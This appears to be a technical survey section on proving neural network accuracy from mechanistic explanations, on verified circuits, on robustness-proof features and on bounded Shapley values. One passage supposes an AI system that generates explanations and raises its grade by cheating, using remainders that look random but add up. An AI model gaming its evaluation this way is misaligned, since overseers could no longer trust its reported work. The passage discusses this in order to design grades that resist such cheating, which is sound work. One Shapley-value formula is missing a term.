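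A stable explanation can still reveal that a network relies on irrelevant features. Some networks, for example, have recognised pneumonia partly from hospital tags on the X-rays. To discourage this, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise large derivatives in the parts of training images that people have marked as irrelevant. Earlier training methods penalised derivatives only at the image itself, but a network can have small derivatives there and still react strongly to a slightly larger change. Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest derivative in a region around the image, which they estimate by random sampling or a search, or bound from above. Across their experiments, networks trained this way made about 20% fewer errors than those trained with the best earlier methods, and marking a fifth of the training examples was enough.

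## Proving the accuracy of a reverse-engineered model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's trained weights, not just its gradients, to describe the algorithm it carries out. A convincing description can still be wrong or incomplete, so they need to test it.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation of how a network works into a procedure that reads the weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is good, the procedure should take far less computation than running the network on every input, and the bound should be close to the true accuracy.

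Suppose training had produced a slightly uneven version of the example network,

y = 1.02·ReLU(x) + 0.97·ReLU(−x),

and the task is to decide whether |x| is above 0.5, with x spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The network answers "yes" if y is above 0.5. The explanation "it computes |x|" leaves out 0.02·ReLU(x) − 0.03·ReLU(−x), which interval arithmetic places between −0.03 and 0.02. The answer is therefore certainly right if |x| is above 0.53 or below 0.48. That covers 95% of the inputs, and the true accuracy is 98.7%.

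This proof takes a few operations and does not depend on the explanation being true. The explanation "it computes x" would leave a much larger remainder and give a loose bound, but the bound would still be correct.

In general, the proof consists of a program C that takes the weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is made once and covers all possible weights. Gross and colleagues give it on paper, for exact real numbers, and leave rounding errors to future work. They measure the length of a proof by the number of operations C performs.

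Some bounds on a network's accuracy can be proved without explaining how the network works. Any network has an accuracy of at least 0%, and running it on every input gives its exact accuracy. Running it on half of the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%, since the network might be wrong on all the others. An explanation is useful to the extent that it allows a higher lower bound to be proved with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

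### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no ReLUs. Training used less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible sequences, but the transformers' average accuracy over all possible sequences is 99.92%.

All 151 networks work in much the same way. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, and raising the number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 47, 20, the 50 therefore receives about 98% of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to, so attending to 50 raises the score of the answer "50" the most. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers and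 the skip connection from the last number to the output both have little effect.

### How the explanation shortens the proof

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Separating attention, copying and the skip connection already saves most of them. Leave the order of the numbers aside, and compare the right answer with one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score exactly when

f(t₁) + f(t₂) + f(t₃) + f(t₄) > 0,

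where f(t) is the attention to t before normalisation, multiplied by the lead that t and the skip connection together give the right answer. For fixed largest and last numbers, the sum for 12, 31, 50, 20 is the average of the sums for 12, 12, 50, 20 and 31, 31, 50, 20. If the network gets both of these right, it also gets the mixed sequence right.

The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each, so the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This "cubic" proof takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees at least 95.31% accuracy. The guarantee is lower than the model's true accuracy because the proof cannot count any mixture that depends on a failed check.

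The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get far more attention. If every other number is at least 3 below the maximum, each receives at most about a fortieth of the maximum's attention. The proof can then assume that each of these numbers has the most harmful effect that any of them has. A single check therefore covers all 6,912 sequences that end in 20, contain 50 once and have two other numbers of at most 47. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the worst such number would add about 43 to a wrong answer's lead if it received all the attention. The two numbers together receive less than 5%, so they add about 2 at most, while copying the 50 typically puts the right answer ahead by more than 6.

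The required gap varies from case to case, so the proof includes a table of gaps. Finding this table with a simple search takes longer than brute force, but only checking counts towards the proof's length. The proof counts sequences whose numbers are too close together as errors, which lowers the accuracy it can prove by 6.9 percentage points in the same network.

In total, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

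| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to one main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, skip connection bounded by singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last figure amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Reducing attention to one pattern saves nothing at this size, but it would help with larger matrices.

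The computation saved grows quickly with sequence length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

### Grading an explanation

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have to be considered together. Across all the strategies, using more understanding of the model gave shorter proofs but looser bounds, because a shorter description usually leaves more out. A looser bound therefore doesn't by itself make an explanation worse than one with a longer proof.

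Among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. One family of proofs describes attention by a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. This pattern was on average 620 times stronger than the next strongest, but the ratio varied between networks. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. In the proof strategy that showed this trend most clearly, the ratio accounted for about 40% of the variation in the bound.

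Gross and colleagues also count the unexplained numbers in each proof, meaning those that have to be looked up. Brute force treats the network as an unknown table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 by 64 entries and two small ones, or about 2¹⁴ entries. Proofs with fewer unexplained numbers tended to be shorter, which supports using length as a measure of understanding. But the evidence comes from one very simple task and from proofs written by people who already knew the mechanism.

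### Pessimal ablation and compounding errors

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, setting the parts of the network it leaves out to zero or to their average and checking whether the network still works. A compact proof instead sets them to the values that make the network perform worst, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. In the uneven network for |x|, pessimal ablation replaced the remainder with −0.03 or 0.02, whichever was worse.

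One small remainder loosens the bound only a little, but several multiplied together can loosen it a lot. Suppose a network multiplies four matrices, and the explanation leaves out a remainder in each. Every remainder is a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. An entry in the product of two remainders is a sum of 100 terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. Most of them cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.1 in size, but a bound that uses only the sizes of the entries is 1. Multiplying by the third and fourth remainders leaves the typical size at about 0.1 but raises the bound to 10 and then 100.

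This is the looseness of intervals in another form, because the bound again multiplies matrices of absolute values.

The attention scores in the real networks also come from a product of four matrices. In the most closely studied network, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns and bounded how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores. For comparison, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale.

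| Method | Bound on the remainder's effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (true value) | 1.85 |
| Remove more structure and multiply some of the matrices first | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Take absolute values at every matrix | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms (root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

The true remainder has less effect than a difference of 1 between two numbers. The bound of 97 is equivalent to a difference of about 14, and the last bound to a difference of about 400, although the numbers only go up to 63. Taking absolute values at every matrix also lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table of proofs.

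Cancelling shared terms before minimising removes some of the looseness. Suppose a sum has two parts, y plus a small term and −y plus a small term, with y in [−1, 1]. Minimising the parts separately gives about −2, which is the dependency problem again. Gross and colleagues first move the average effect of y from one part to the other, so that y cancels. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

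### Modular addition

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layer, and nonlinear layers like this are the hardest to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier work had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had not explained how the ReLU layer combines these angles.

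Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For a few frequencies k, each neuron has its own phase φ, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ).

If the neurons' phases covered the whole circle, their contributions would integrate to ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. A finite set of neurons approximates this integral with rectangles, one per neuron.

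The proof bounds the error of this approximation by splitting ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. The z/2 term is linear, so it can be tabulated separately for a and b. For the |z|/2 term, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at any point the rectangle's height is off by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding these errors takes one pass over the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

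For the four main frequencies, the guaranteed relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is loose because the proof ignores that errors from neighbouring rectangles, some too wide and some too narrow, partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know no quick way to account for this. A cruder argument already guarantees 0.85, so the explanation lowers the bound from 0.85 rather than from 1. The result also bounds only the layer's output error, not the accuracy of the whole network.

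### Choosing between rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare conflicting explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. According to one earlier explanation, such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements; according to another, each neuron responds to certain families of rearrangements, called cosets.

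Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found additional structure that links the two. Each group of neurons works with a small set of vectors, and every rearrangement merely permutes the vectors in the set. In an idealised network built this way, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. One run therefore checks all 14,400 input pairs. The proof has four steps:

1. Build the idealised network from the explanation.
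2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every other answer.
3. For each input pair, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

On 100 trained networks, the average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half of the networks got a bound near 100% and most of the others got 0%. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. For the 55 networks without such departures, the average was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

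The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, but it may still be true. Its observations about individual neurons are correct, but it leaves many weights undetermined, and the proof sets them to their worst values. Someone might also find a less wasteful way to turn it into a proof. A bound of 0% is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high bound is strong evidence for one.

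Experiments that alter a network's activations had not established whether the coset explanation was correct. It had passed several such tests, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results on a network to which it could not apply.

### Proofs from automatically found features

People wrote all these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the activations in many layers with one shared list of features, most of them inactive on any given input. The proof assumes that the features describe every layer correctly, then bounds the error of this assumption layer by layer:

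new error ≤ K · (previous error) + (error added by this layer),

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K were 2 everywhere, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 5 after nine layers.

The bound is informative within a single ReLU layer but still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole language model. The error added by such a layer comes largely from several features acting on the same neuron, so the paper uses this part of the error to measure how features interact. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised the strongest feature's average share at each neuron from 30% to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. Reducing interactions makes the features easier to analyse one at a time, but it hasn't yet produced a proof for the whole model.

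### Harmless noise

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judge four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and whether an explanation makes testable predictions. They consider compact proofs promising because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity. They call informative bounds for much larger models a gold standard, but note that nobody knows how to obtain them. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so this assessment is not independent.

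The main obstacle is noise that doesn't harm the network's performance. If an explanation leaves this noise out, a worst-case bound has to assume the noise does as much damage as possible. After a few layers, the assumed errors can grow so large that the bound guarantees nothing, even if the explanation covers everything that matters. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate.

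In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross points out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a particular collection means comparing every pair. He suggests training networks to remove noise that has no function. This wouldn't work for noise that comes from parts of the network with a function elsewhere. Those parts would need to be arranged systematically so that their overlap is provably small.

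Gross and colleagues also suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. For the four random matrices, treating the signs as random gives an estimated error of about 0.1, compared with 100 in the worst case. ARC, which funded their project, works on mechanistic estimates of this kind.

Such an estimate no longer guarantees anything. If every entry of the four matrices were 0.1, the true error would be 100, but an estimate based only on the entries' sizes would still be 0.1. This matters most if an AI system produces the explanations and training rewards it for high grades. Gross wants a grade that such a system can't raise by cheating, and a sound bound provides one. The system could raise an estimated grade by finding explanations whose remainders look random but add up instead of cancelling. An estimate may still be more useful for comparing explanations that people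 have proposed in good faith, because the coset explanation's bound of 0%, for example, doesn't show how much of the network it explains.

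## Explanations checked by bounds: proof features, circuits and Shapley values

Writing a compact proof requires first working out the algorithm a network uses. General verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't need this, and they already run on ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have therefore begun to use them for interpretability, to examine which neurons a robustness proof depends on, search for small parts of a network that provably behave like the whole, and bound how much each input feature contributes to an output.

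### Which neurons a robustness proof depends on

A robustness proof contains bounds on thousands of neurons, too many for a person to read. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) presents a method, ProFIt, that reduces such a proof to a few neurons in the last hidden layer.

ProFIt starts with a network, a set of similar images and a verifier that has already proved that the network classifies every image in the set correctly. During the proof, the verifier computed a set, such as a zonotope, of possible activations for the last hidden layer. ProFIt projects this set onto each neuron separately, which gives one interval per neuron. Banerjee and colleagues call each interval a proof feature.

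The output layer is linear, so the right class's lead over another class is a weighted sum of these neurons. Suppose the lead is

2h₁ + 0.5h₂ − h₃ + 0.1h₄ − 1.

ProFIt ranks the neurons by priority, which is a neuron's absolute weight times the largest absolute value in its interval. Removing the neuron can change the proved bound by at most this amount.

| Neuron | Weight | Interval | Priority | Smallest contribution to the lead |
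|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | [2, 3] | 6 | 4 |
| h₃ | −1 | [0.5, 1] | 1 | −1 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₄ | 0.1 | [1, 2] | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With all four neurons, interval arithmetic proves a lead of at least 4 − 1 + 0 + 0.1 − 1 = 2.1. ProFIt sets the outgoing weights of the lower-ranked half to 0 and runs the verifier again, which gives a bound of 2. The proof still holds, so ProFIt discards h₂ and h₄. It then tests h₁ alone, which gives a bound of 3, and discards h₃ as well. If a test fails, ProFIt keeps the higher-ranked half permanently and continues with the lower half. Because it halves the candidates each time, 1,000 neurons take about ten tests.

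Banerjee and colleagues prove that the remaining neurons are always enough for the proof, though a smaller set may exist. But that proof applies to the network with the other neurons removed. In the example, h₃ counts against the right class, and removing it raised the bound. If h₃ could reach 10, the original network would no longer be provably robust, yet h₁ alone would still give a bound of 3. The selected neurons therefore show the evidence for the right class but can leave out the evidence against it.

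In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a few neurons were usually enough. For one digit classifier with 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer, ProFIt kept an average of 3.3. The same procedure kept 36 when it ranked neurons by gradient and 162 when it ranked them at random.

When Banerjee and colleagues switched verifiers, the highest-ranked neuron stayed the same in more than 95% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) found that even intervals and zonotopes gave the same highest-ranked neuron in 97.9% to 100% of the cases both could prove. The ranking therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the verifier.

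### Robust for the wrong reasons

ProFIt also maps the pixels that affect a proof feature. For each pixel, it measures how far the midpoint of the neuron's interval moves when the pixel's range widens slightly. This is an odd measure, because if a neuron depends linearly on the pixels, both ends of its interval move equally far in opposite directions and the midpoint doesn't move. The 2023 version instead averaged ordinary gradients over 100 random images from the set. It led to similar conclusions, so the conclusions probably don't depend on the midpoint measure.

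The maps for the highest-ranked neuron differed between training methods:

| Training | Pixels that affect the highest-ranked neuron |
|---|---|
| Standard | Parts of the object, but also much of the background |
| Adversarial | Mainly the object |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | Very little background, but parts of the object are missing too |
| Adversarial and certified combined | The object, with little background |

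Neither the number of successful proofs nor the size of the explanation indicates this. When each pixel could change by 0.02, the verifier proved 459 of 500 properties for the standard digit classifier and 415 for the adversarially trained one, which had a larger last hidden layer. The standard classifier also had the smallest explanations, with two neurons on average.

A network can therefore be provably robust for reasons that a person would reject. A classifier that recognises ships by the water around them may never change its answer when pixels change slightly, but it will still fail on a ship in dry dock. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using the maps to choose between equally robust networks.

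The evidence for the differences is weak, because Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye on selected images. They also treated all background pixels as irrelevant, which is questionable for digits, where the blank space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8.

### Circuits with a guarantee

ProFIt analyses only the last hidden layer. Much work in mechanistic interpretability instead looks for a circuit, a part of the computation graph that accounts for some behaviour of the whole network. Researchers test a candidate circuit by ablation or, more generally, patching, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with any chosen values.

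Testing a circuit on single inputs can be misleading. For example, one circuit in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) keeps p = ReLU(x) and sets q = ReLU(−x) to 0. At x = 0.1, the circuit and the network both return 0.1. But if x can vary by 0.3 from there, it can fall to −0.2, where the network returns 0.2 and the circuit returns 0.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines two guarantees that cover such variations. Both use a few reference inputs x₁, …, x_k and a tolerance δ.

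- **Input robustness.** The activations outside the circuit have fixed values. For every input within a distance ε of some reference input, the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most δ.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit receives a reference input xⱼ, and the activations outside it come from a run of the network on another input z. For every z in a given region, the circuit's output differs from the network's output on xⱼ by at most δ.

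In the example, let xⱼ = 0.1 and let z range over [−0.2, 0.4]. The replaced value of q is then between 0 and 0.2, so the circuit returns a value between 0.1 and 0.3, while the network returns 0.1. Patching robustness holds for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1.

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the network next to the original, fix everything outside the circuit in the copy, and give both networks the same input. α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two outputs. Analysing both networks together lets shared terms cancel. On [0.2, 1], for example, both outputs equal x, so linear bounds give a difference of exactly 0.

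For patching robustness, the original network runs on z and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the copy runs on xⱼ.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network. It goes through the components from the last layer to the first and removes each one if the guarantee still provably holds without it. Some components may therefore remain only because the verifier's bounds were too loose or it ran out of time.

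### How the circuits compare

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, guides a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. The components are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit is for a batch of three images, all from the same class in the case of the classifiers.

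The comparison method runs the same search but checks the outputs only on the three images themselves. In the table, "robust" is the share of the comparison method's circuits that also met the guarantee for nearby inputs.

| Network | Components | Size, images only | Robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
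| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those from the comparison method, which took less than a third of a second per circuit. That method is a weak baseline because it doesn't test any variations of the images. Checking a few thousand random variations might have exposed many of the failures in much less time than a proof takes.

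The results for patching robustness were similar. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of the circuits that the search found using zeros or averages were robust. The verified circuits were about the same size but took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. On CIFAR-10 they contained an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 filters (91%), so they explain very little.

For classifiers, the experiments compare only the score of the correct class. A circuit can therefore match this score within δ and still give another class a higher score, so the guarantee does not cover the predicted class.

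### Several circuits for one network

More than one circuit can satisfy the same guarantee. Hadad and colleagues show this with a network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. It combines six components by XOR, an operation that returns 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. (For such values, XOR equals |x₁ − x₂|, so the example network could compute it.) The components are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0.

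Equal components cancel in pairs, so the network returns x₂. The first component, which reads x₂ directly, is a valid circuit on its own. Another valid circuit reconstructs x₂ from one copy of x₁ and one of x₁ XOR x₂. The two circuits share no components, yet both match the network on every input.

Removing components one at a time can also stop before reaching a smaller circuit that works. Removing any single component from the circuit x₂, x₁, x₁ breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks the guarantee. They show that adding components never breaks a combined guarantee, in which inputs and replaced activations both vary, provided that activations that can occur separately can also occur together. The network for |x| violates this condition on [−1, 1], because p and q can each be 1 but not at the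 same time.

Another algorithm computes a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. It looks for groups of components that no valid circuit can omit entirely, then finds the smallest set with at least one member from every group. For some of the 50 digit images tested, the size of the circuit from the simple search matched this limit, so no smaller circuit exists for those images if the condition holds.

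### Bounds on Shapley values

While circuits describe the inside of a network, Shapley values divide its output among its input features. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, applies them to features such as a patient's age or a region of an image.

Let v(S) be the network's average output if the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others take values from background data. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

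φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S with i added) − v(S)),

summed over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average change in the output when feature i joins, over all orders in which the features could join.

For y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) at a = b = 1, with 0 as the background value for both features, the output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with a alone, 1 with b alone and 2 with both. Adding a first raises the output by 2 and adding it second raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Adding b first raises the output by 1 and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so the Shapley value of b is 0.5.

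The sum for each feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, so computing them one by one is hopeless for large n. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius and colleagues bound many terms at once. They give every feature j a switch mⱼ, where 1 means present and 0 means absent, and feed the network

mⱼ · (actual value) + (1 − mⱼ) ·.

If the switch can take any value in [0, 1], one run of a bound propagation method covers both cases. In the example, when b has switch m, adding a changes the output by

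ReLU(1 + m) + ReLU(1 − m) − ReLU(m) − ReLU(−m).

For m in [0, 1], intervals place this change in [0, 3]. Linear bounds reduce it to 2 − m, so the Shapley value of a lies in [1, 2].

To tighten the bounds, the algorithm splits the sets into those with b and those without it. The change is exactly 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Each group has weight ½, so the value is 1.5. In general, a group that fixes s features, r of them as present, has weight

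1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r of s items. Multiplying each group's lower bound by its weight and adding the results gives a lower bound on the Shapley value, and the upper bounds work the same way. The algorithm keeps splitting the groups that contribute most to the gap. If the network is linear across a whole group, the change is constant there and the group needs no more splitting.

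### How far the bounds reach

Boetius and colleagues compared their program with an optimised one that tries every set of features. These are some of the median times for ten inputs per dataset. The percentages give the largest half-width of an interval, relative to the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or took longer than 600 seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | All sets | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
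|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

For sonar, an interval of plus or minus 10% is often too wide to show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, since each of the 60 features would account for only 1.7% of the output if they shared it equally. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the program found no tight bounds.

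The number of features is a poor predictor of how hard the exact values are to compute. The program found them in 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten 2 divided into 64 squares, although there are 2⁶⁴ sets of squares. Absent squares were given the background value of 0, or black. Much of the image is already black, so the presence or absence of many squares probably made no difference.

When Boetius and colleagues widened a single hidden layer from 1 to 32,768 neurons on the mushroom data, the computation time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. But nearly all these networks solved the task perfectly and may have learned similar functions. Smooth activations took longer. Computing the exact values took 670 seconds with eight tanh neurons, compared with 25 seconds with eight ReLUs.

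Most people estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, which is much faster than computing them exactly. With exact values, researchers can check these estimates on networks where they previously couldn't. On the datasets tested, the newer estimator LeverageSHAP was more accurate than the widely used KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR, which had done well on tree-based models, was erratic.

### From a verified property to an understood mechanism

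Verifiers limit all of these methods. Banerjee and colleagues note that ProFIt cannot yet handle vision transformers or classifiers for large photographs. The regions covered by the proofs are also small. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, ProFIt analysed proofs in which each colour value can change by up to 0.2/255. Image files usually store these values in steps of 1/255, so the original is the only stored photograph in such a region. A circuit's guarantee covers three images and their close variations, and other images of the same class may need different components.

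Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verifiers are complex programs whose bugs could make their results unsound. One safeguard is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, reliable program can check.

Even if verifiers were flawless and handled larger networks, there would still be a gap between the property they check and the explanation. Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x compute the same function, so even exact Shapley values cannot show which of the two a network uses. The values also depend on the background data. In the example with a = b = 1, changing the background value of a from 0 to −1 changes the exact Shapley values of a and b from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 0, so whether b appears to matter depends on the background chosen.

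ProFIt's guarantee covers the neuron's interval, but the claim that the neuron responds to the object rather than the background comes from looking at a picture. The guarantee for circuits covers the match between outputs, and the XOR example shows that two different mechanisms can match those outputs equally well.

A verified property is better evidence for an explanation if it would not hold if the explanation were wrong. Suppose someone claims that q handles the negative inputs in the network for |x|. A verifier can prove that setting q to 0 does not change the output for x in [0.2, 1], but this would also be true if q did nothing. A better test is to prove that setting q to 0 lowers the output by at least 0.2 for every x in [−1, −0.2]. The same arrangement of two networks can check this. For a larger network, a person still has to translate the explanation into such properties, and a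 verifier cannot check whether the translation leaves something out.
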